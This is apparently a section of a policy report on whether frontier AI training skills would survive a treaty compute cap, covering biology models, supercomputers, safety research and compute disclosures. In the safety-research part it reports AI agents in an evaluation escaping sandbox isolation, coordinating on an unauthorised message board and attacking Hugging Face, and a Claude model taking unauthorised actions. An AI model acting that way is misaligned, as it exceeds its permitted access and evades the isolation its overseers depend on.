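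Data preparation for biological models has less in common with data preparation for text models. Biologists start from curated databases, so they do not have to filter out advertisements or spam. They also do not have to choose a mixture of web pages, code and mathematics, which is a major problem in training text models. They do have to deal with duplicates, because many proteins are near copies of their evolutionary relatives, and they cluster sequences by similarity before training.

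Evaluation differs even more from language-model work. ProteinGym, a standard benchmark, compares a model's scores with more than 200 sets of laboratory measurements of mutated proteins. If a test protein has close relatives in the training data, a good score may only reflect recall. Leaked test questions cause the same problem for language models, but spotting a leak in protein data requires a biologist's knowledge. After pretraining, scientists usually fit a small model to the large model's outputs or fine-tune the large model on a little labelled data. Neither method resembles the agent training for Kimi K3, which used 51 million sandboxes.

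### Movement between the two kinds of team

Some people have worked on both. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spent part of a sabbatical helping engineer Evo 2. The core of the ESM group began at Meta's AI laboratory, left to found EvolutionaryScale, and is now at Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation. Its leader, Alexander Rives, still publishes with several people he worked with at Meta.

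Brockman's case shows that frontier engineers can be useful on a scientific model almost immediately. A state preparing a breakout needs people to move the other way, from scientific models to frontier training, and these examples provide little evidence of how well that works. That switch would probably go well for someone who had trained language models before the ban and less well for someone who had only trained models on DNA.

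Methods, like people, move between language modeling and biology. Hyena, the design behind Evo 2's architecture, began as a replacement for attention in language models and was then adapted to DNA. *dnaHNet* reports that a newer design needs 3.75 times less compute than Evo 2's architecture to reach the same loss on DNA. Article VIII would restrict research into a gain that large for general-purpose models, but might allow it as genomics research. Only testing would show whether the gain carries over to text.

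### How a carve-out could keep a team together

Suppose a government obtained an exemption for one genome-model training run of 10^25 FLOP each year and assigned 200 engineers to it (all invented figures). At the rates used earlier for language models, the run would occupy 5,000 H100s for 23 days, cost about $10 million and be interrupted about 55 times. Each lost day would waste over $400,000. The engineers would spend the rest of the year on small runs, forecasts and software, which is close to how a pretraining team works. The whole arrangement would be very cheap for a state.

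The best people might come without encouragement, because under a cap of 10^24, a project like this would be one of the few places where a pretraining specialist could still do a large run. Newcomers could also watch veterans make expensive decisions, which no other permitted work would allow at this scale.

None of this would violate the agreement. The project could produce and publish a good genome model, and the work would still keep the team's frontier training skills current. To tell whether a government was deliberately preserving a frontier team, inspectors would have to judge whether the project was larger than the science required.

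Team size gives inspectors one clue. The 2026 paper on Biohub's newest protein models has 41 authors, according to its entry in the references of *Scaling RNA Foundation Models through Iterative Refinement* (2026), and the Biohub paper covers laboratory experiments as well as training. Author lists leave out some support staff, so a team of 80 would be plausible, but it would be strange to find 300 people with hardly any biologists among them. Under Article IX, inspectors could track where former frontier researchers work, interview them, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research.

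It is harder to say how big a run the science needs. By the common rule of about 20 tokens per weight, ESM3's data would justify a model of 39 billion weights and a run of 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The same rule applied to Evo 2's data gives 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 26 times the cap. Neither number is reliable, because the rule comes from text and DNA has its own ratios. But they show that a government could use the quantity of DNA data to justify a run far above the cap.

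Inspectors would do better to ask whether larger models are more useful to scientists, and the evidence on that is mixed so far. *ViroBench* (2026) tested how well versions of Evo 2 could continue short viral gene sequences. The model with 1 billion weights matched 26.9% of the sequence, the one with 7 billion matched 27.1%, and the one with 40 billion matched 27.2%. On a separate measure, though, the largest scored about twice as high as the smallest. The test is hard for Evo 2 because the only viruses in its training data are those that infect bacteria. Using broader evidence, Cai and colleagues similarly conclude that models have become better at handling unfamiliar sequences mainly because each token carries more information, such as a protein's local structure, and less because of added weights.

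Many biologists cannot run the largest models. *GENERator* (2025) reports that the 40-billion-weight Evo 2 was too demanding to test on local machines and that Nvidia's online version kept timing out. An application for a training run ten times larger should explain who would use the result.

Text in the training data is the most serious sign, because it could mean that the project is training a general-purpose model. Article IV would let inspectors see the data. Using a tenth of a 10^25 FLOP run on text would take 10^24 FLOP, the entire allowance for an ordinary language model. But scientists have good reasons to include some text. In 2025 OpenAI made a protein model by further training a scaled-down GPT-4o on protein sequences and some biological text. The treaty could count the FLOP used on text towards the ordinary cap, and treat any project that starts from an existing language model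 as post-training.

Labeling a model "scientific" doesn't establish that it isn't a frontier model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes GPT‑Rosalind as both a frontier reasoning model and a purpose-built scientific one. If developers could train models like that under a life-sciences exemption, the exemption would allow much of what the cap is meant to stop.

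### General models are taking over some of the work

The need for large scientific runs may be shrinking. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general models can design proteins using reasoning and code. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) gives the details. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets, and 35 of the 322 laboratory-tested designs (10.9%) did so. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported 19%, though the two models weren't tested head to head. Specialised models also supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's designs and chose which to test. In a purely computational benchmark, OpenAI's newest internal model scored 43.7%, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion.

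Claude did better in the laboratory when it had more help. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports success against 14 of 15 targets, with 22% to 35% of designs binding. Horsman's *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (2026) points out that Claude did this by running specialised models that protein designers already use. Wilke's *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem* (2026) credits one of these models, Biohub's ESMFold2, which Claude used to score its designs.

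These results support continued work on specialised models, but not necessarily on huge ones. General models may even replace some large specialised models. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) tested whether models could predict the next amino acid when given the start of a little-studied protein. Claude Fable 5.2 did better than every open protein language model in the test. It could also make these predictions for proteins first published in August 2026, so it had learned something beyond individual sequences. The other companies' models showed no sign of this ability.

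A cap would weaken this argument over time. Fable 5.2 could stay in use, but its owner could train it further with only 10^23 FLOP per run. For a model with 104 billion active weights, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, that is enough for about 160 billion tokens, a fifth of ESM3's training data. As laboratories produced new measurements, scientists would want to train new models on them. Pressure for a carve-out would therefore probably grow during a long ban, though the case for one is weak now.

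AI may also do much of the engineering that people would otherwise do under a carve-out. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes a general-purpose research model that made more than 30 biology models run about four times faster on average, in under four weeks. That work involved running finished models, which is easier to check than a training run. Still, a scientific team that delegated its software work this way would keep less skill than one would expect from its headcount.

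### The verdict on scientific models

| Job | Does training a model the size of Evo 2 or larger exercise it? |
|---|---|
| Preparing data | Partly. Duplicates matter in both, but the sources are cleaner and very different |
| Choosing architecture and settings | Largely, within the whitelist |
| Predicting results from smaller runs | Largely. The method is the same and the constants differ |
| Splitting a model across chips | Largely, except for spreading experts |
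| Keeping the arithmetic stable | Largely |
| Recovering from hardware faults | As much as a language model of the same size would |
| Reinforcement learning | Hardly |
| Evaluation | Slightly. The tests come from biology |
| Deciding when to stop or roll back | Largely, if the run is long and expensive |

On the four-question test, a large scientific run is the same task as pretraining for most of the nine jobs. Its scale and coupling depend entirely on the carve-out. A run at 10^25 FLOP would resemble that of a serious language model in both respects, while a typical weather model needs only a few dozen chips. Loss spikes and broken machines appear in the same way and cost as much per chip. A poor choice of data can take longer to discover, because confirming it may require laboratory experiments.

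Whether the right people would do this work often enough depends on what the negotiators allow. If they let scientific runs go well above the cap, a state could keep a pretraining team in good practice for decades, and the team would lack only experience with text and reinforcement learning. If they limited scientific runs to 10^24 FLOP, engineers would get about the same practice from them as from training small language models, and would probably have more reason to do them.

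## Running scientific supercomputers

Simulations of the climate or an exploding star need no exemption from a compute cap because they don't train an AI model. The supercomputing centres that run them could go on using tens of thousands of chips together on one problem.

### Exascale machines

An exascale computer does at least 10^18 calculations per second on 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking, measures this speed by having each machine solve a very large set of linear equations. Five machines reached exascale speed on the June list, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that the same five led the November list.

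| Machine | Speed (10^18 per second) | Main processors | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2.20 | 45,400 | 42.2 MW | 8,000 |
| El Capitan, US | 1.81 | 45,000 | 29.7 MW | 45,000 |
| Frontier, US | 1.35 | 38,400 | 24.6 MW | 15,000 |
| Aurora, US | 1.01 | 63,700 | 38.7 MW | 54,000 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 1.00 | 23,500 | 15.8 MW | 23,500 |

TOP500 counts cores, the small calculating units inside a chip. The processor numbers are its totals divided by the number of cores in each chip or server. The last column is a rough comparison of peak speeds on 16-bit numbers, except for LineShine, which has no AI accelerators. LineShine's figure reflects its result on a benchmark that mixes high and low precision.

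Private AI clusters are far larger than scientific supercomputers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2, the biggest cluster operating in September, at 946 megawatts of IT power. The five exascale machines together draw 151 megawatts. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world has installed more than 15 million H100-equivalents for AI. The five machines add up to about 1% of that.

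### What the staff do

Hundreds of research groups share a supercomputer, so the staff's most visible job is scheduling. Users submit jobs to a queue, and a program assigns each job a set of chips for a limited time. The staff decide who goes first and try not to leave thousands of chips idle while a very large job waits for enough to come free. They also maintain the network, replace broken parts, and help scientists rewrite code that runs well on 100 chips but badly on 10,000.

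To protect long jobs from breakdowns, they save checkpoints. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely loses more work in each crash. A standard rule, the Young–Daly formula, balances the two:

best interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

TOP500 does not list how often machines fail. At the rate Meta reported for its Llama 3 training, a job on all of Frontier's 38,400 processors would stop about every 80 minutes. If saving the job's progress took two minutes (an invented figure), the formula would give a save interval of about 18 minutes. Frontier's hardware differs from Meta's, so the true failure rate could be much higher or lower, but anyone who runs jobs across a whole exascale machine has to plan for failure, as teams training frontier AI models do.

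### How simulation differs from training

In a weather simulation, each chip typically holds one patch of the atmosphere. It calculates a few minutes of weather, swaps the values along the patch's edges with the chips holding the neighbouring patches, and repeats. As in pretraining, one slow chip holds up the rest, but most of the other details are different.

| | Simulation | AI training |
|---|---|---|
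| Numbers | Mostly 64-bit | 16-bit or 8-bit |
| Usual bottleneck | Fetching data from memory | Arithmetic, then traffic between chips |
| Traffic | Mostly between neighbours, with occasional totals across the machine | All copies of the model pool their updates at every step |
| Software | Stable codes, often decades old | Python libraries that change every few months |
| Storage | Writes large results | Reads data constantly and writes checkpoints |
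| Length | Hours or days per job | Weeks or months |

TOP500's second test, HPCG, resembles many real simulations more closely than the main test does, because the chips spend most of their time waiting for memory. LineShine and El Capitan each reach only about 1% of their main score on it. Language-model training on Frontier, by contrast, has run at 32% to 38% of peak speed, and memory was not the limit. Someone who has spent years reducing how often programs access memory has a related skill, but would have to learn which delays matter in training.

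A physicist can also catch mistakes in a simulation by checking whether it conserves energy, but a language model's loss follows no conservation law that would allow a similar check.

### Trillion-weight tests on Frontier

Oak Ridge National Laboratory tried an early version of frontier training on its own supercomputer, Frontier. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team set up a model with a trillion weights, which needed at least 14 terabytes of memory. Each of Frontier's GPUs works as two separate chips with 64 gigabytes each, so the team spread one copy of the model over 512 of these half-GPUs. They divided the layers into 64 groups and split each group across the eight half-GPUs in one server.

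The 64 groups work like an assembly line, so some sit idle while the line fills and empties. The idle share is roughly the number of groups divided by the number of small batches, so with 1,600 small batches it was about 4%. Each half-processor reached 32% of its peak speed. The setup kept 87% of its efficiency when the team increased the number of half-processors to 3,072 and kept the total batch fixed.

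If all of Frontier could maintain that speed, it would reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in two and a half days, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take more than three years. The full machine probably could not maintain that speed, because the training batch would be too large. The largest test used 4% of the machine. Filling the rest would take 150 copies of the model, each with its own 1,600 passages of 2,048 tokens. The total batch would be about 490 million tokens, seven times the size that the K2 engineers decided was too large. Dash and colleagues named training failures from oversized batches as a major obstacle to using much of Frontier.

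The trillion-weight model also ran for only ten steps, because the test was meant to measure speed. A run that short gives engineers good practice at dividing a model, but no practice at dealing with a loss spike in the second month of training.

The software may have been the most transferable part of the work. The standard training programs were written for Nvidia chips, but Frontier uses AMD chips. The team converted the code, worked around a compiler feature that failed on AMD hardware, and got AMD's developers to help adapt missing libraries. A state that lost access to Nvidia's chips would need people who can do this.

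AxoNN, a program for dividing models among chips, produced similar evidence. *Democratizing AI* (2025) timed single training steps on Frontier and used them to predict how long full runs on 2 trillion tokens would take. With 8,192 half-processors, a model with 80 billion weights would need 25.5 days. That run would use about 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under MIRI's cap. A model with 640 billion weights would need 15 months.

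The paper gives a scaling efficiency above 90% for both models, but its figures for the larger one work out to about 70%. Sixteen times as many half-processors cut the predicted time from 14 years to 15 months. An earlier AxoNN paper, *A 4D Hybrid Algorithm to Scale Parallel Training to Thousands of GPUs* (2023), reached 57% of peak speed on 1,024 chips of Perlmutter, an American machine with Nvidia hardware. Like the Oak Ridge tests, these runs measured speed and didn't produce finished models.

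### Apertus, a complete run on a public machine

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre went much further in 2025. With two universities, it trained Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion weights, on a supercomputer called Alps. Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a network link of 25 gigabytes per second (*Apertus*, 2025), half as fast as the links between DeepSeek's servers. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the work from the centre's perspective.

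The main run lasted about three months, used up to 4,096 chips and took over 6 million chip-hours. Each chip processed about 723 tokens per second, which works out at 31% of its peak speed. At that rate, the whole run used roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times MIRI's cap. At 4,096 chips, the system kept about 80% of its efficiency.

This is the best available test of whether supercomputing skill carries over to large-scale training, because the centre's experienced staff had never supported a complete run of this kind at such a scale. Much of what went wrong was in the layers they knew best:

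- Some control messages travelled in the same network lane as bulk data, so congestion delayed them. The engineers traced this with the manufacturers and moved the messages to another lane.
- A timing bug in the operating system kept crashing servers. Developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version that the centre had validated for Alps still contained it.
- Other users' jobs slowed the shared storage, and training speed swung up and down until the team moved its data to solid-state drives.
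- Old file data filled up the chips' memory and did not clear properly, so training jobs ran out of space. The staff began checking that at least 90% of each chip's memory was free before a job started.

Some faults appeared only at scale. Part of Nvidia's software occasionally crashed at start-up, which hardly mattered in small tests but made a large job almost certain to fail. During later reinforcement learning, programs on the same server had about a 0.6% chance of choosing the same random port number. On 256 servers, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.994^256, or about 79%, close to the 78% that Coles and colleagues report. An engineer who had worked only on small clusters might never have seen either problem.

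The team's experience with the big model did not prepare them for everything. When they moved to a version with 8 billion weights, storage problems they thought they had solved came back, because the smaller model read its data faster. They also had to adjust their tuning habits from simulation. The chips divide a fixed power budget between memory and arithmetic, and shifting some of it to arithmetic made training faster.

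The staff's scheduling skills were directly useful. They chained jobs so that a new one started when the last ran out of time, and had the scheduler signal each job shortly before its time limit so that it could save a final checkpoint. They used the Young–Daly formula to set the checkpoint interval at 250 steps, or about 24 minutes at full scale. They could also move servers from other work to the training run when a deadline was near.

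The main work took about eight months, including preparation, training two models and post-training. That is fast for a first attempt and suggests a good supercomputing centre can learn to support large training runs in well under a year. But the centre had help that a state in breach of a treaty might lack. Engineers from Nvidia and HPE, which built Alps, worked on the problems with the centre's staff. More importantly, the university researchers designed the model, chose the data and wrote the training recipe. The staff fixed an incompatible piece of the researchers' code and made it about 20% faster, but did not have to decide whether the model should use it.

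Under MIRI's cap, the same team could repeat roughly the first two weeks of the run. They would still encounter the start-up crashes, network faults and storage problems, but would be much less likely to see the rare failures that Coles and colleagues say became more important over several months.

### Public machines built for AI

Supercomputing is moving towards AI, so its staff may be better prepared by the time any cap takes effect. Only 27 new systems entered the November TOP500 list, the fewest in its history, and 翁 reports that the organisers see growth shifting to large AI clusters. Governments are now buying such clusters for their own laboratories.

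The largest American effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump established in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) counts 297 research projects at 369 institutions after one year. One of them, GridFM 2.0, aims to use AI to simulate up to a billion electricity grid scenarios in a day. Projects like this bring simulation experts into daily contact with people who train models.

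The mission's first AI supercomputer, Lux, is running at Oak Ridge. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that Lux entered the November list in 14th place and is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal with AMD.

Argonne National Laboratory is waiting for two supercomputers, Equinox and Solstice, and Equinox appears to be late. University of Chicago's *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle* said that Equinox would have 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and Solstice 100,000. IT Pro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* gave a delivery date of the first half of 2026 for Equinox and none for Solstice. Argonne's *Next-Generation AI Systems*, an undated page that was online in June 2026, describes both as still being planned, and *Genesis Mission*, from the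 laboratory's computing centre, ALCF, places them in early development. In late November, the Department of Energy was still describing Lux as the only AI supercomputer that the Genesis Mission had deployed, so Equinox had probably not arrived.

Solstice would matter most for a treaty. If each of its Blackwell chips equals 2.5 H100s and MIRI's other assumptions hold, Solstice could reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in a little over an hour and complete a frontier run of 10^27 FLOP in about 46 days, far faster than any existing exascale machine.

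Other projects are smaller or less advanced. *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (Department of Energy, 2026) announced plans for two machines at Los Alamos with Nvidia's newest chips. *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* (Kelly, 2026) reports a deal for another public AI machine in Europe.

In China, according to 翁, the Shenzhen centre instead built LineShine with Chinese processors and a Chinese network, without American accelerators, and 22 applications have already run across the whole machine. If LineShine could train a model at a tenth of its mixed-precision benchmark speed, it would reach MIRI's cap in about two weeks. It would be a poor machine for frontier training, but the people who built its network and coordinate its ten million cores have skills needed to run any large cluster.

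### What a cap would mean for the centres

Frontier is more than 900 times as fast as the largest cluster that could go undeclared under the MIRI draft. Every centre with a machine like it would have to declare the machine and accept inspection. For a university, that might be little more than a nuisance. But El Capitan is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine the United States letting Chinese inspectors see what the machine runs.

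Inspectors could instead try to make the machines bad at training. The slow links that the draft permits would ruin simulations as well, but slowing only low-precision arithmetic would do less damage. Frontier is about seven times faster on 16-bit numbers than on 64-bit ones. If it trained in 64-bit at a third of its peak 64-bit speed, it would take about 46 years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. It could still reach 10^24 FLOP in 17 days, so the slowdown would prevent a frontier run but would not enforce the cap.

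Machines like Lux and Solstice are harder to fit into an agreement. Their owners bought them for AI, and limits on low-precision arithmetic would defeat that purpose. A government could use them for small models, serving and simulation, but they would also be the obvious place for any large scientific run that a carve-out allowed. Public laboratories might then get much of the large-scale training practice that private companies had lost.

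### The verdict on supercomputing

| Job | Running simulations | Supporting a language-model run near the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | No | Slightly. Staff handle storage and researchers choose the text |
| Choosing architecture and settings | No | Hardly |
| Predicting results from smaller runs | Speed only | Speed only |
| Splitting a model across chips | Partly. The problem is similar and the method differs | Largely |
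| Keeping the arithmetic stable | Slightly. Most work uses 64-bit numbers | Partly |
| Recovering from hardware faults | Largely | Largely |
| Reinforcement learning | No | Only if the project includes it |
| Evaluation | No | Hardly |
| Deciding when to stop or roll back | Hardly. Staff restart jobs but do not judge a loss curve | Partly |

On the four-question test, simulation is a different task from frontier training for most of the nine jobs. Where the tasks overlap, simulation offers single runs that keep tens of thousands of chips synchronized, which no other lawful work would reliably provide under a low cap. Crashes and slow networks appear in the same way as in frontier training and waste expensive machine time, but faults in what a model is learning don't arise.

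Running scientific supercomputers provides frequent practice, but it does little to keep frontier training skills current because few of the people doing it have those skills. Most supercomputing staff have never worked at a frontier laboratory, and few of the 150 or so people whom David Luan would trust with a giant budget are likely to take a job there. The centres are more useful as a reserve of infrastructure engineers, whom a government planning a breakout could recruit to get a new cluster working. The Swiss experience suggests that these engineers would learn quickly, but somebody else would have to supply the training recipe.

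## Safety research and the staff who move into it

People who can write a training recipe are more likely to do safety research during a ban than to work at a supercomputing centre. The leading laboratories already have safety teams that use the same models and chips, and the MIRI draft leaves most of their research lawful. How much training practice the newcomers got would depend on their work, since studying the effects of training data may require pretraining several models, while testing finished models requires no training.

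### The engineering behind the research

Evaluations test what a finished model can do and how it behaves. When the model acts as an agent, each attempt needs a sandbox, as in reinforcement learning. Keeping the sandboxes isolated can be the hardest part. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

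An evaluation of that size takes little computation. If 1,200 agents each processed a million tokens (an invented figure) with a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, they would use about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP. That is a fortieth of what the MIRI draft allows for training without approval, and the draft doesn't count running finished models anyway.

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model. A common method is to run the model on a lot of text, record the numbers that pass between its layers, and train a second network to break them down into recognisable features. DeepSeek-V3 represents each token as about 7,000 numbers at every layer. Recording one layer for a billion tokens produces about 14 terabytes of data, and running the model takes 7 × 10^19 FLOP. A second network with a million features would have about 14 billion weights and take another 8 × 10^19 FLOP to train. Researchers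 on such a project run a very large model and train a medium-sized one, but the second network has only two layers, so they learn little about keeping a deep model stable.

Some of this research is moving closer to the work of serving models to customers. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team will concentrate on safety work that can pay off within 18 months, because fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Engineers who maintain such monitors have to keep them fast enough for customer traffic, as a serving team does with the models themselves.

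Alignment training is post-training that aims to improve a model's behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, 2026) reports that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Anthropic does not publish its models' sizes, but training Kimi K3.1 Pro on 100 million tokens (again an invented figure) would take only 6 × 10^19 FLOP. Much of the skill is in choosing the examples and checking whether the improvement carries over to new situations.

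Pretraining experiments come closest to frontier training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about biological threats from the training data would make a model safer. In one version of their filter, a word list flagged suspicious documents and a classifier decided which to remove. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models trained on filtered data resisted later attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, even when fine-tuned on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

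Training each model on about 550 billion tokens took 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, more than twice what the MIRI draft allows without approval. The draft's whitelist also covers data preparation, so the technical body would have to accept the filter before anyone could test it at this size. A researcher could then reasonably ask for a bigger run, because a larger model might infer the filtered-out knowledge from the remaining data. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, and a broad reading of that term could justify a run above the cap.

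### Anthropic's delayed run

The closest real example of frontier staff moving into safety research is under way at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, says that the company had already paused the training of unreleased models once this year, for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

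On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a longer delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company wanted better alignment and security before training its next generation of models, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He says no incident prompted the decision, and that the delay will continue if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January.

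Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, cites a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the delay, though far from all of it.

The staff moves may last much longer than the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, most of them from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. More than 100 others are now following. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include several of the company's most senior capabilities leads. Some of these people may well belong to the small group that David Luan would trust with a giant computing budget.

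At the same time, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improve. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research into better models. Amodei wants a law that sets this waiting period at perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Outsiders disagreed about how much the delay would slow the company. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies the path to superintelligent AI. In that model, a six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day waiting period, full automation of AI research would arrive about two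 weeks later in the model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses 14 days as hopelessly inadequate.

In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the user Archimedes suspects that there was no real pause, and asks whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would spend the six weeks on post-training, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, in effect answers such doubts by pointing to the researchers who are changing jobs, which is some loss to the company whatever its training schedule was.

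A simple formula gives a rough idea of that cost. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a company with 1,000 capabilities researchers (an invented number) moved 100 of them to safety research, its capabilities labour would fall by a tenth and progress would slow by about 6%. Cutting the share of compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%, as in Dean and Larsen's illustration, would slow progress by about 42%. The formula behind these estimates treats all researchers as equal, so it understates the effect of losing senior leads. But AI agents now do part of the labour, so losing 100 people matters less.

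### What six weeks can show about skills

A six-week delay would cause too little skill loss to detect in one training run, where a single spike in training loss that is hard to fix can add days. At Benkard's rate for aircraft production, a team that stopped work completely for six weeks would lose about 5% of its experience and need about 4% more labour afterwards. Tatel's average for individuals implies a fall in accuracy of about 0.11 standard deviations.

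Anthropic's engineers did not stop work either, and six weeks between large runs may be quite normal, so a smooth run in January would provide almost no evidence about the effects of a five-year ban. A troubled run would be just as hard to interpret, because the new model will probably differ from the last one in size and design.

The case shows that a company can move a large group of frontier staff quickly when its leaders want to. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so investors did not punish it. A state that wanted to move people back after several years would face a different problem, and this case cannot yet show how that would go.

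The people who moved indefinitely could eventually provide much better evidence. If Anthropic recalled some of them for a large run in 2028, an observer could record how long they took to become useful, how often they needed help, and how their diagnoses of loss spikes compared with those of engineers who had stayed. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get roughly the same access as employees. They could start by recording how the January run goes, for comparison with a later one.

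### Where safety work becomes capability work

An agreement that restricts capabilities research but encourages safety research needs a way to tell them apart, but the same project can often serve both. An evaluator who builds a hard coding test with automatic scoring has also built a reinforcement learning environment. When an interpretability researcher finds why a model makes a certain mistake, the training team learns what to fix. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began largely as a way to make models do what people want, and it also helped turn them into successful products.

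A definition of capabilities work can't rely on researchers' intentions, because inspectors can't check them and a company has good reason to describe its work as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore look for a definition that would still slow progress if companies reframed their projects to get round it. They note that the simplest would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but they prefer a narrower one, partly so that companies can use the rest of their compute to improve safety.

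Westover and Sheffield would rather their definition count harmless work as capabilities research than miss useful capabilities research. They also treat work that needs little computation as negligible. That makes sense for slowing AI progress, but it ignores skill, because engineers can get good practice from experiments that use very little of a company's total computation. If the category of narrow safety work proved too hard to judge, they suggest dropping it and counting that research as capabilities work too.

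### Audited compute disclosures

Dean and Larsen's November 2026 proposal would make this distinction part of regular public reporting. Their colleague Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every plan for slowing AI needs something similar. Otherwise, a company could obey a restriction on the chips that inspectors watch while breaking it on its other chips.

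The company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, how many chip-hours it used, and which code and data it involved. AI classifiers and people would then sort the jobs into categories. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The company would also describe around 30 of its non-capabilities projects, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked.

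Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two sets of percentages. These are examples, not data from any company.

| Use of compute | Example without a slowdown | Example with a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
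| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

Internal inference includes evaluations, internal coding agents and generating answers for reinforcement learning, and the company would divide it between capabilities and safety. Borderline work would count as capabilities work if it had any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improved safety. Dean and Larsen admit that many cases would remain hard to classify, and that they are not very confident in any single detail of the proposal.

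Few real figures are available. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic put safety work at about 6% of its research compute for the week of 13 to 20 July. The example without a slowdown happens to imply the same share, since safety work gets 4% of all compute and research of both kinds gets 68%. Anthropic's estimate covers one week and uses its own classification, so an auditor applying the stricter rule might find a different share.

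The rule would affect some kinds of safety research much more than others. Dean and Larsen list data filtering among the central examples of capabilities work. A study like *Deep Ignorance* might escape that label, because removing text on biological threats does little to make a model more capable, but an auditor would see a team filtering data and pretraining models. Tests of a finished model would be much easier to defend. A strict rule would therefore tend to restrict the safety research that gives the most practice in frontier training, although Dean and Larsen designed the rule to slow progress, not to affect skills.

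The accounts would not be precise enough to enforce a low cap on single training runs. Dean and Larsen estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think auditors with extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%. That would weaken the limit, but 21% is still far below the 66% that capabilities research gets in the example without a slowdown. A cap on single runs would be much easier to break unnoticed. At a company with 100,000 H100s, 6% is 6,000 chips, which could complete a run at MIRI's cap in about two days.

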